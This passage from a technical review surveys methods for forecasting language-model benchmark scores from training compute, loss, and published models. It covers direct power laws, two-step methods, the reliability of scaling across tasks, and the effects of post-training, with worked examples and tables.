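Bhagia and colleagues also tried two other quantities for the intermediate step. One of them, the loss on general text from C4, reduced the ARC-Challenge errors to 0.9 and 2.5 points. Its average errors over the eight tests were about 2.0 and 3.5 points, lower than those in the table. They still recommend the loss on correct answers, because it did better on the two largest tests and should suit a wider range of tasks. Their choice is reasonable, but a forecaster must choose a quantity before seeing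 the target's score, and these results don't give a dependable rule for doing so.

The other quantity included the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues had identified as the missing information. It converted to accuracy more reliably, but was hard to predict precisely enough. On PIQA, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as the quantity fell from 0.69 to 0.65 nats. On MMLU, the final forecasts were off by 9 and 10 points, compared with less than 1 point for the simpler measure.

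All these results come from comparing the probabilities a model gives to the full answers, a format that suits small models. When the question lists the options and the model must pick A, B, C or D, models below several billion parameters do little better than chance. Bhagia and colleagues could forecast MMLU in this multiple-choice format only by using results from the target model's own training run, up to about halfway through for the 7-billion-parameter model and a quarter of the way through for the larger one. The errors were then below half a point, but by that stage the developer has already paid for much of the run.

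### From compute straight to the score

Direct prediction avoids the choice of an intermediate loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, which the ICLR conference published in 2026, proposed the law

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the test score as a fraction, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately to each test. The law applies to models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. A plain power law for the score couldn't fit the data, because some scores rose slowly, then faster, then slowly again. Applying the power law to the logarithm of the score gives a curve with that shape.

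The formula resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval, but Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms for individual problems. Their formula therefore predicts the average score, which developers usually report.

On multiple-choice tests, guessing already earns points, so Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the score:

Q′ = (Q − chance) / (1 − chance)

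On a test with four options, the chance score of 25% becomes zero and a score of 40% becomes 20%. The average score of ten tiny models serves as the estimate of chance, and the fit excludes any run that scores less than five points above that estimate.

The study included 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. To test the law, the researchers fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute:

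| Test | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 |
| PIQA | 1.5 |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 |
| WebQS | 1.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 |
| Average | 2.0 |

The results on programming are encouraging because the scores come from running the programs the models wrote. However, the models solved only about a tenth of the LBPP problems, so an error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score. Caballero and colleagues' formula with one break had a slightly higher average error than the simpler law, at 2.5 points, but it did better on six of the twelve tests, so the data don't clearly favour either curve.

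Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-step prediction compounds errors, because the second step uses a predicted loss that is already slightly wrong. When they fitted two-step methods to their own runs, the average error was 4.4 points with a straight line in the second step and 4.7 with a sigmoid, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. (The paper gives 2.0 for the direct law in the other comparison, and both figures are averages over benchmarks.) On ARC-Challenge, the sigmoid method fitted the small runs better than Caballero and colleagues' formula did but predicted the large runs less accurately.

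Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they tried to predict scores from model size and data in one step, their errors averaged more than 30 points, probably because they were fitting a formula with seven constants to only 16 final results. In their fitted curve for CommonsenseQA, model size made no difference. Krajewski and colleagues' law has only two constants, so a strange fit like that is much less likely.

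The ladder's results on ARC-Challenge give some support to the argument that errors compound across the two steps. But those errors can also cancel, and the second step can use extra information, such as copies of the model saved partway through training. Two-step methods can also use very small models, since the loss on correct answers may improve while scores remain at chance, whereas the direct law needs models whose scores have begun to rise. Where every small model already scores well above chance, direct prediction looks like the better default, especially for programming tasks, which have no single correct answer on which to measure the loss.

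The direct law still depends on the training data. Krajewski and colleagues' main data mixture was 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. When they trained models on C4 alone, general question-answering scores followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

They also extended the law to repeated sampling on coding problems and to different ratios of tokens to parameters, where the average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. Under the basic law, enough compute would bring any score to 100%. Since some tests contain wrong or ambiguous answers, the paper includes a version with a lower maximum score.

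### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer trains two models with the same recipe and tests them on programming problems, where random guessing scores zero. The smaller model, trained with 10^20 FLOP, scores 0.30, and the larger, trained with 10^21 FLOP, scores 0.45. The developer wants to predict the score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP.

1. Take the negative logarithm of each score. This gives 1.204 for 0.30 and 0.799 for 0.45.
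2. Divide the second number by the first. The result is 0.663, so ten times the compute multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.663. (This corresponds to α = 0.178.)
3. Apply that factor twice more, because 10^23 is a hundred times 10^21. This gives 0.799 × 0.663 × 0.663 = 0.351.
4. Convert back to a score. The exponential of −0.351 is 0.70.

The forecast is therefore about 70%. It is sensitive to small changes in the measured scores:

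| Score at 10^21 FLOP | Forecast at 10^22 FLOP | Forecast at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

An error of two points in one small model's score becomes an error of about four points in the forecast. The likely size of the error depends on the test. In Bhagia and colleagues' ladder, the scores of the last ten saved copies of one model had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only 0.1 points on MMLU. Training more models would help, because a curve fitted to a dozen runs depends less on any one of them.

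The correction for chance matters even more here. If the same scores came from a multiple-choice test with four options, rescaling would turn 0.30 and 0.45 into 0.067 and 0.267. Following the same steps and converting back would give a forecast of about 0.80 instead of 0.70. A small error in the smaller model's score would change the forecast a lot, because that score is only five points above chance. This is at the limit of what Krajewski and colleagues would include.

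A forecast over a factor of 100 also goes well beyond the range in which Krajewski and colleagues tested their law. The 66% to 74% range allows for an error in one score, but not for a change in the curve's shape.

### Predicting from published models

Most researchers can't afford dozens of training runs. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used 77 base models, from 21 families, already released by other developers. Compute alone is a poor guide across families because one developer may train a much more capable model than another with the same compute. They therefore used the models' scores on common benchmarks to predict their performance on other tasks.

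Those common scores tend to rise and fall together. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis to find weighted combinations of scores that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. The first combination, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

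Within a family, the measure of general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much ability they gained from the same amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues assume that once a model's three measures are known, its family does not affect its score on a new task, so they can use one sigmoid for all the models.

They tested this on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the two tasks that weren't arithmetic, they fitted the curve to models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount used for the smallest Llama 2 model, and checked it on larger ones. The curve predicted the larger models' scores much better than a fit based on compute. With so many models, some of the apparent jumps also turned out to be smooth but steep curves.

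Ruan and colleagues made similar forecasts for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. They closely predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, using results from weaker models. HumanEval scores had a large weight in both predictions, which suggests that programming skill was useful for these tasks, though a correlation between published models can't show why.

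They also registered their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the forecasts were accurate. Registering the formulas in advance guards against choosing one to suit the results, but using a formula still requires the new model's scores on the common benchmarks, so someone has to train and test the model first. To predict the ability of a model that hasn't been trained, a forecaster would have to extend its family's line from compute to general ability and then apply the formula, which brings back the risk of compounding errors.

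Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also use published models, but they estimate the high end of the scores that models reach after post-training, given the amount of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, their estimate is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

### Learning the shape of the curve

The methods described so far all assume a formula for the curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026; not the PassUntil team) instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how scores change during training. NeuNeu learned from 144 public training runs, which used six model sizes and 24 datasets. Each run had scores on 66 tasks, giving 9,504 score histories.

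For a new run, NeuNeu predicts a range of likely future task scores from the scores so far, the amounts of compute between them, and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text.

Hu, Pan and colleagues gave it the first 20% of each test run and asked it to predict the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, which use the same kind of sigmoid as Bhagia and colleagues' second step. The logistic laws were given the true average loss at each future point, which a real forecaster would not have. However, each task's logistic curve was fitted across runs with many different datasets, and a curve fitted to a single recipe might have done better.

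The network kept about 90% of the improvement when it was given only past scores, with no information about loss. Adding individual token probabilities supplied the other 10%, while adding average probabilities instead gave no benefit. So for a run already under way, a task's past scores were much more informative than the model's average performance on general text.

NeuNeu also had lower errors than logistic laws on 13 tasks it was not trained on, and on models with different architectures. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws. It also estimates its uncertainty by giving a range for each score, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the actual scores contained 77.6%.

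This makes NeuNeu a good tool for deciding whether to continue a training run. It can't replace small runs for deciding whether to start a training run, because it needs results from the first fifth of that run. The test covered only classification tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work for tasks where the model writes programs.

### Comparing the forecasts

The errors in the table below can't be used to rank the methods, because the forecasts cover different distances and tasks. Gadre and colleagues also express their forecast error as a percentage of the error rate, while the others use percentage points. Of the score forecasts listed, only OpenAI's was made before the model in question had finished training and without using any of that model's results.

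| Forecast | Inputs | Extrapolation ratio | Tasks | Error | Made before the target was trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-4 | Compute | At least 1,000 | Six groups of HumanEval problems | No figure published | Registered before training ended |
| Gadre and colleagues | Compute and tokens per parameter, then loss on general text | About 24 | Average of 17 tasks, RedPajama data | 0.05% | No |
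| Bhagia and colleagues | Model size and data, then loss on correct answers | About 80 and 200 | Eight multiple-choice tests | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average | No |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | Up to 6.7 | Twelve tests, including programming | 2.0 points on average | No |
| Ruan and colleagues | The target's scores on common benchmarks | Not based on compute | Four BIG-bench tasks and two agent benchmarks | Lower than a fit on compute for the BIG-bench tasks | Formulas registered before the release of 20 test models, but forecasts need the trained model's scores |
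| Hu, Pan and colleagues | First 20% of the target's own run | Up to 5 within one run | 66 classification tasks | 1.99 points on average | No, the run must be under way |

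## When does the relation between loss and task scores hold?

Most of the accurate score forecasts are for tests on which small models have already made progress. Gadre and colleagues dropped 29 of their 46 tasks before making their main forecast, and Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored too close to chance. A developer who cares about one particular ability can't always switch to one that is easier to forecast. Developers therefore need to know how often unselected tasks follow a predictable curve, and which changes to the training or the test can make scores depart from it.

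### Eighteen tasks out of 46

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted the scores of Gadre and colleagues' models on all 46 tasks against the models' loss on held-out text. They looked for tasks whose scores followed the exponential curve from the earlier study. With the right transformation of the loss, such a curve becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend to larger models.

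They found a close fit on 18 tasks, or 39%, and sorted the other 28 into five irregular patterns. The scores in this table are invented, for five models in order of falling loss:

| Pattern | What happens to the score as the loss falls | Example scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | It rises along a smooth curve | 30, 34, 39, 45, 52 |
| Inverse | It gets worse | 50, 47, 43, 38, 33 |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction | 30, 38, 44, 39, 33 |
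| Noisy | It rises overall, but with a lot of scatter | 30, 41, 33, 47, 40 |
| Trendless | It moves in no consistent direction | 26, 24, 27, 25, 26 |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then climbs steeply | 25, 25, 26, 48, 70 |

CommonsenseQA was one of the nonmonotonic tasks. PaLM's scores on Redefine fell, which is inverse scaling, while Du and colleagues' models began to improve on school mathematics only late, which is a breakthrough. BoolQ looked trendless in a different set of models. A curve may be noisy just because the test is short, since a model with a true success rate of 50% will often score anywhere from 45% to 55% on 100 questions.

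### What the 39% measures

The paper sorts the curves by their shape and gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit. With only 46 tasks, the classification of borderline cases can noticeably change the share counted as predictable. Moving five tasks into the predictable group would raise that share to 50%, and moving five out would lower it to 28%.

The definition of "predictable" is also strict. A breakthrough task counts as irregular even if an S-shaped curve describes it well, because nobody can extend such a curve reliably from its flat part. Meta and Bhagia et al. had some success with S-shaped curves, though mainly by starting from the loss on correct answers.

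A more serious problem is that many of the models may have been too weak for many of the tasks. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters and took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train. Du and colleagues' small models stayed near chance on exam questions and school mathematics with up to three times that compute. Lourie and colleagues don't report how many of the 46 tasks were near chance, but Gadre and colleagues' filter gives some indication. On the 29 tasks they dropped, no model with 154 million parameters scored even ten points above chance, though larger models may have done better on some of them.

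When scores are near chance, almost any of the irregular patterns can appear by accident. On a 500-question test with four options, guessing gives scores with a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. Scores from five models that have learned nothing can therefore form a curve that rises, falls or does both.

So the 39% is best read as what a developer would find with models of this size and these tests. With larger models, some tasks that now show no trend might become predictable, and a task that now looks smooth might show a reversal. But a developer who has only the small models can't make a usable forecast from a flat or erratic curve, whatever its cause.

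Lourie and colleagues limit their claim similarly. They call these scaling laws unreliable "under current practice" and compare them to training neural networks, which was notoriously difficult until researchers learned to do it routinely. They also note that they may have missed biases shared by the two projects whose data they used.

### Why other studies report good fits

The 39% figure is consistent with Gadre and colleagues' accurate forecasts of an average score. Both results come from the same family of models, and an average can follow a smooth curve even when many of the tasks in it do not.

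Krajewski and colleagues forecast scores on single tasks well, but their training data contained plenty of code and mathematics. When they trained on C4 alone, they had nothing to fit their law to in those subjects.

Krajewski and colleagues measured how accurate forecasts are for tasks that show steady progress, while Lourie and colleagues measured how often tasks show it. A developer needs both numbers. If a method has an error of two points on the tasks where it works, but works on only 39% of tasks, its usefulness for coding depends mostly on whether coding is one of those tasks. Coding was one of them for the models and data that Krajewski and colleagues used.

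### The choice of text for measuring loss

Training losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text, because some text is harder to predict. Researchers therefore compare the models' losses on the same held-out text. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of held-out text can change which training data looks better.

They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. They measured the loss first on C4 and then on a collection of text in 100 programming languages:

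| Test | With loss measured on C4 | With loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two training sets look equally good | C4 looks better |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Suppose, for example, that a model trained on C4 and a model trained on RedPajama both score 50% on HellaSwag and both have a loss of 3.0 on C4. On code, the C4 model has a loss of 2.4 and the RedPajama model has a loss of 1.4, because only the RedPajama model was trained on much code. The two models sit at the same point on a plot of scores against C4 loss. On a plot of the same scores against code loss, the C4 model reaches 50% with a much higher loss, so C4 seems to produce more ability at any given loss.

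A claim that one dataset gives better scores "at equal loss" is therefore incomplete unless we know which text was used to measure the loss. Comparing scores at equal compute avoids this problem because it doesn't use the loss.

### The same task in two studies

Even when loss is measured on the same text, the relation between loss and a task's scores can differ between two laboratories. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of *DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025), a project that uses small models to predict which training data will work best. The two projects share ten tasks and some training data. For the comparison, Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 saved copies of DataDecide models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

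Three of the ten tasks scaled differently in the two projects:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.
- On BoolQ, DataDecide's scores showed no trend, while Gadre and colleagues' showed one more clearly.

The BoolQ result is the least worrying, because Lourie and colleagues trace it to the narrow range of losses among the DataDecide models. If a score rises by ten points when the loss falls by 0.5 nats, the scores of models 0.1 nats apart will differ by about two points, which noise can hide. Testing models with a wider range of losses solves this.

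CommonsenseQA is more troubling because the pattern itself changed. The projects used different software to run the tests, and Gadre and colleagues' version offered fewer answer choices, which raises the score from guessing. The two programs also differed in their prompts, the number of solved examples they showed, and whether the model saw a list of options or only had to assign a probability to each answer. The models' architectures also differed in some details. We can't tell from this comparison which of these differences caused the change.

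Some irregular curves may come from mistakes. Gadre and colleagues ran at least some of their experiments with an early software version that had the wrong answer key for Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations. A model that learned to answer correctly would have lost points, so Lourie and colleagues left the task out of their comparison. When a score falls as models improve, checking the answer key is a sensible first step.

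### A formula from one loss to another

A forecast of coding ability that starts from general text first has to predict the loss on code. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed a formula for this step:

L₁ = K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is a model's loss on the kind of text it trained on, and L₁ is the same model's loss on some other text, such as code or the correct answers to a test. E₀ is the irreducible loss on the training text, and E₁ is the lowest loss that any amount of this training could reach on the other text. K and κ are constants estimated from the data. The formula raises the reducible loss, L₀ − E₀, to the power κ, multiplies the result by K and adds E₁.

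The exponent κ determines whether further progress on the training text becomes more or less valuable for the other text. The table shows how much L₁ falls for each drop of 0.2 nats in L₀, with K = 1:

| Reducible loss on the training text | Fall in L₁ if κ = 1.5 | Fall in L₁ if κ = 1 | Fall in L₁ if κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| From 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
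| From 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six datasets, including some with no code and one with only code. For models trained on web text with little code, κ was above 1 for code, so as the models got better at English, each further improvement helped less with code. On multiple-choice tests, κ was often below 1, so later improvements in the training loss helped more. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for these tests is rare in the training text, so models learn it late. This fits Michaud and colleagues' theory that models first learn the skills that are useful most often.

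The floor E₁ may matter even more to a developer who wants a model to write working code. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that when a model was trained on one kind of text and tested on another, the floor could be well above the loss that training directly on the second kind would reach. If the formula is right, more compute can't close that gap, and the developer would have to add code to the training data.

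Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that the formula extrapolated well to larger training runs. They fitted it to runs of up to 4.84 × 10^19 FLOP, then tested it on one 3.3-billion-parameter model per dataset, trained with about 20 times as much compute.

They also used a version of the formula to relate models trained on different datasets, pairing models with the same number of parameters and training tokens. A developer who already has a scaling law for one dataset can use it to predict the law for another. With as few as eight models trained on the new dataset, this method gave much better predictions than fitting a law to those eight alone.

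These are all forecasts of loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues chose to predict the loss on correct answers because it was more stable than accuracy on single tasks. They found no sudden jumps in this loss, but accuracy could still jump.

### Evidence that equal loss brings equal ability

There is good evidence that models with the same loss tend to get the same task scores, even if they differ in size or amount of training. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including one by Du and colleagues of models with up to 32 billion parameters. If models with equal loss always had equal abilities, developers could compare training methods by loss alone, even without knowing how to forecast any particular score.

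*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a roughly linear relation between loss and test performance. The title refers to compression because a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. A linear trend across models shows that lower loss usually goes with better scores, but two models with the same loss can still fall on opposite sides of the line.

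Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one part of the recipe at a time to find out what moves a model off the line. They fitted Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula to each group of models, using more than 6,000 saved copies in total. Changing the training data shifted the fitted curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture usually shifted it only slightly, and the model size, the length of text the model could read at once, and the optimisation settings made almost no difference.

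The architectures were quite different. Llama is a transformer, which can look back at every earlier token in its input. Mamba is a state-space model, which instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it as it reads. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value, and the version of the Pile leaves out copyrighted text:

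| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on correct answers in five tests | Loss on correct answers in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

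The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on correct MMLU answers are 2.24 and 5.33, respectively. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do far worse on the test answers than the FineWeb-Edu models. The two architectures usually had similar results when trained on the same data.

Among the FineWeb-Edu models, though, Llama had a slightly lower loss than Mamba on general text but a higher loss on the correct answers to ARC-Easy (5.73 compared with 5.27). Mayilvahanan and colleagues also point to two possible exceptions. Some published models that use the same parameters for reading and predicting tokens did not follow the expected curve. In another group's work, starting with a shallow network and adding layers during training changed the accuracy reached at a given perplexity.

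Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the relation much. This claim goes further than their evidence, because two of the three architectures they compared (GPT and Llama, but not Mamba) are transformers, and the exceptions they mention suggest that training choices other than data matter.

Their results also don't extend to test scores. One of their Mamba models followed the formula on ARC-Challenge but never scored above chance. Two models can have the same loss on the correct answers and still get different questions right, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities they assign to the wrong options.

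### Models with equal loss and different abilities

The clearest evidence against the idea that loss predicts task scores comes from models that have learned their training text almost perfectly. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the exact irreducible loss. They trained models until their loss was close to it, then compared their scores on new tasks.

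Liu and colleagues generated one set of text from a random grammar and another from a chain of hidden states. For a more realistic set, they used text written by OPT, Meta's open language model, with a vocabulary of 2,000 common tokens. The models learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The researchers tested the models by either fine-tuning the whole network on a task or training a simple classifier on its internal features.

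They found three ways to get different results from models with almost the same loss:

- Models that kept training after the loss had stopped falling did better on the tasks.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Models trained in the usual way did better than models trained with an extra objective designed to harm task performance without changing the loss.

They also considered an imaginary model whose internal features were the correct probabilities for every missing word. It would have the lowest possible loss, but a simple classifier did worse with its features than with those of a trained network. So predicting text perfectly doesn't guarantee that a model's features are the most useful ones for a new task.

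Among models with the same loss, those with better task scores tended to have flatter solutions, meaning that small changes to their parameters raised the loss less. Liu and colleagues also proved that a standard training algorithm favours flat solutions once the loss reaches its minimum, which may explain why training beyond that point helped.

A network's shape may also matter. According to Liu and colleagues, *Scale Efficiently* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) found that deep, narrow transformers did better on tasks than shallow, wide ones with the same pretraining loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied depth and width but saw no such effect. The results may differ because *Scale Efficiently* studied fine-tuning, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured losses without further training.

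Liu and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence about what happens after fine-tuning than about the scores of base models. If two models assign identical probabilities to every possible text, they must get the same score on any test that uses only those probabilities. Differences in their internal features can show up only when someone trains the models further or examines their internals.

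Ordinary language models are also far above the irreducible loss, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Two such models with the same average loss may be good at predicting different kinds of text, so their test scores can differ even without fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues mention work by Xie and colleagues in which larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity. This is a direct counterexample to the claim that models with similar loss have similar task scores, although most comparisons with fixed training data have found only small differences.

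### What careful tuning can and can't fix

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie et al., 2026) relies on the idea that models trained on the same data have equal ability when their loss is equal. If that is true, a researcher can lower a model's loss and expect its task scores to improve. The paper then concentrates on measuring loss accurately in very small models.

The smallest models need the most tuning because good training settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding at least one such combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. With only four tries, the researchers could not see any scaling law.

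A developer who tunes models of every size equally lightly will tend to make the smallest ones look worse than they are. The fitted curve will then be too steep, and the forecast for a large model too optimistic. Tuning small models thoroughly is practical, since Lourie and colleagues estimate that a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Poor tuning affects the forecast of loss from compute more than the relation between loss and ability. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments, changing the learning rate or its schedule moved models along the same curve from one loss to another, not onto a new curve. A badly tuned model got the results one would expect from its higher loss. (They tried only common settings, and excluded one optimiser because most of its runs failed.)

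Lourie and colleagues did check the link between loss and ability, but only in small models, with at most 134 million parameters. They compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. When they plotted accuracy against loss on several multiple-choice tests, models of both designs fell on the same trend. But many models this small score close to chance on harder tests, and two models that are both guessing will get similar scores however their abilities might later develop. The result supports the assumption for easy tests such as ARC-Easy, but the study didn't test it for large models or for tasks such as writing programs.

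Better tuning didn't make long extrapolations reliable either. Fits of the law to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss. This uncertainty affected which of the two designs seemed better at large scale. The design that did worse in the experiments would eventually overtake the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared one.

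### Ranking two recipes and forecasting a score

Developers often run small experiments just to choose between two recipes, which is DataDecide's purpose. Choosing correctly can be much easier than forecasting a score. Suppose a developer predicts that recipe A will score 60% and recipe B 64%, and the large models score 70% and 73%. The developer still picks the better recipe, because both forecasts are too low by about the same amount.

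An accurate forecast can also lead to the wrong choice. If recipes A and B are predicted to score 70.5% and 70.0% but actually score 70.0% and 70.8%, both errors are below one point, yet the developer picks the worse recipe. NeuNeu's forecasts had a small average error but still ranked the worse of two runs higher almost a quarter of the time.

Rankings can also change with scale. Suppose recipe A scores 30% in a small model and B scores 27%, and both follow Krajewski and colleagues' law. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the negative logarithm of the score by 0.70 for A and by 0.62 for B. Their scores are then 43% and 44% at ten times the compute, and 55% and 60% at a hundred times. Someone who tested only the small models would have chosen A. Testing each recipe at two or more sizes can show that the gap is closing.

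Loss on general text is a poor guide when the training recipes use different data. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparison, choosing by this loss would have meant picking the Pile over FineWeb-Edu, even though FineWeb-Edu gave a much lower loss on the test answers. Lourie and colleagues (2026) accept this limit and recommend their method only for improving a model while the data stays fixed. When choosing between datasets, it is safer to compare small models on the task itself or, if their scores are still near chance, on their loss on the correct answers.

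### Conditions for relying on the curve

Taken together, these studies support using a curve from loss to a task score under the following conditions:

1. The small models and the large one use the same data mixture. This condition has the strongest evidence behind it, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.
2. The developer measures loss on text close to the task. For a coding forecast, this means correct programs, or at least code.
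3. Several small models score clearly above chance, and their losses cover a wide enough range to show a trend.
4. The prompt, the number of solved examples, the answer choices and the scoring are the same for every model.
5. The developer tunes the small models thoroughly and checks the curve on at least one larger model that was not part of the fit.
6. All the models are base models, or have all had the same further training.

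The evidence for these conditions covers a limited range of models and tests. Du and colleagues compared model sizes up to 32 billion parameters, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own Llama and Mamba models at only about 420 million. Almost all the tests were multiple-choice, so there is less reason to expect the relation to hold when a model has to write a whole program.

The first condition is the hardest to meet from one generation of models to the next. Developers keep changing their training data to improve their models, and each change can alter the relation between loss and scores. A curve fitted to last year's models may therefore predict the scores of this year's models poorly, even if the loss forecast is accurate.

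## How do post-training and inference compute change the forecast?

The last of those conditions rarely holds for the systems people use. Developers train a base model in several more stages before releasing it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which includes instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The finished system may also run code, search the web and write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

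All of this can raise scores without lowering pretraining loss. For instance, the step-by-step example that helped the largest PaLM model on NeQA changed only the prompt, so the model's weights and pretraining loss stayed the same.

Post-training can also help a model outperform one that took more compute to train. GPT-5 does better than GPT-4.5 on hard mathematics and programming tests even though, by Epoch AI's estimate, it took less training compute. An accurate forecast of pretraining loss wouldn't have helped predict this, since GPT-4.5 probably had the lower loss.

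The developers of the leading closed models, including those released in 2026, generally don't publish how much compute they used in total or how they divided it between pretraining and RL. Outsiders have to estimate both, so their forecasts would be uncertain even with a perfect formula.

### The scores that post-training can reach

One way to handle the variety of post-training methods is to forecast the best scores that developers typically get from a given amount of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues did this with about 5,000 models with published scores and 2,400 that they tested themselves, released between 2022 and 2026.

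Many of these models share a base model, and therefore have the same pretraining compute. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, 633 entries came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 alone. An average over such entries would mostly show how well a typical user fine-tunes a model. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the boundary that 98% of scores fall below, using the S-shaped curve

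q = y₀ + h / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

where q is the boundary, z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, h is its height, and a and b set its position and steepness. They didn't allow b to be negative, so the curve can never fall. To keep the curve near the top of the data, the fit penalises a score above it 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it (49 is the ratio of 98 to 2).

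| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise written instructions | 82.8% | Some early change |
| BBH | A mixture of difficult BIG-bench tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a mathematics collection | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | Stable |
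| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

To test whether the boundary was stable, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next. If the boundary had not moved, 2% of the newer models would have scored above it. On the four stable benchmarks, between 0 and 4% did.

That test is weaker than it sounds, because a boundary set far too high would have no models above it and still pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared boundaries by the penalty used in the fit. On new models, the S-shaped curve's penalty was about 21% lower than that of a flat boundary that ignored compute, so including compute helped, but only moderately. Each test also covered only the next three months and amounts of compute that earlier models had already used. The results support using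 the boundary for next quarter's models within that range of compute, but they are much weaker evidence about a model with ten times as much compute as any before it.

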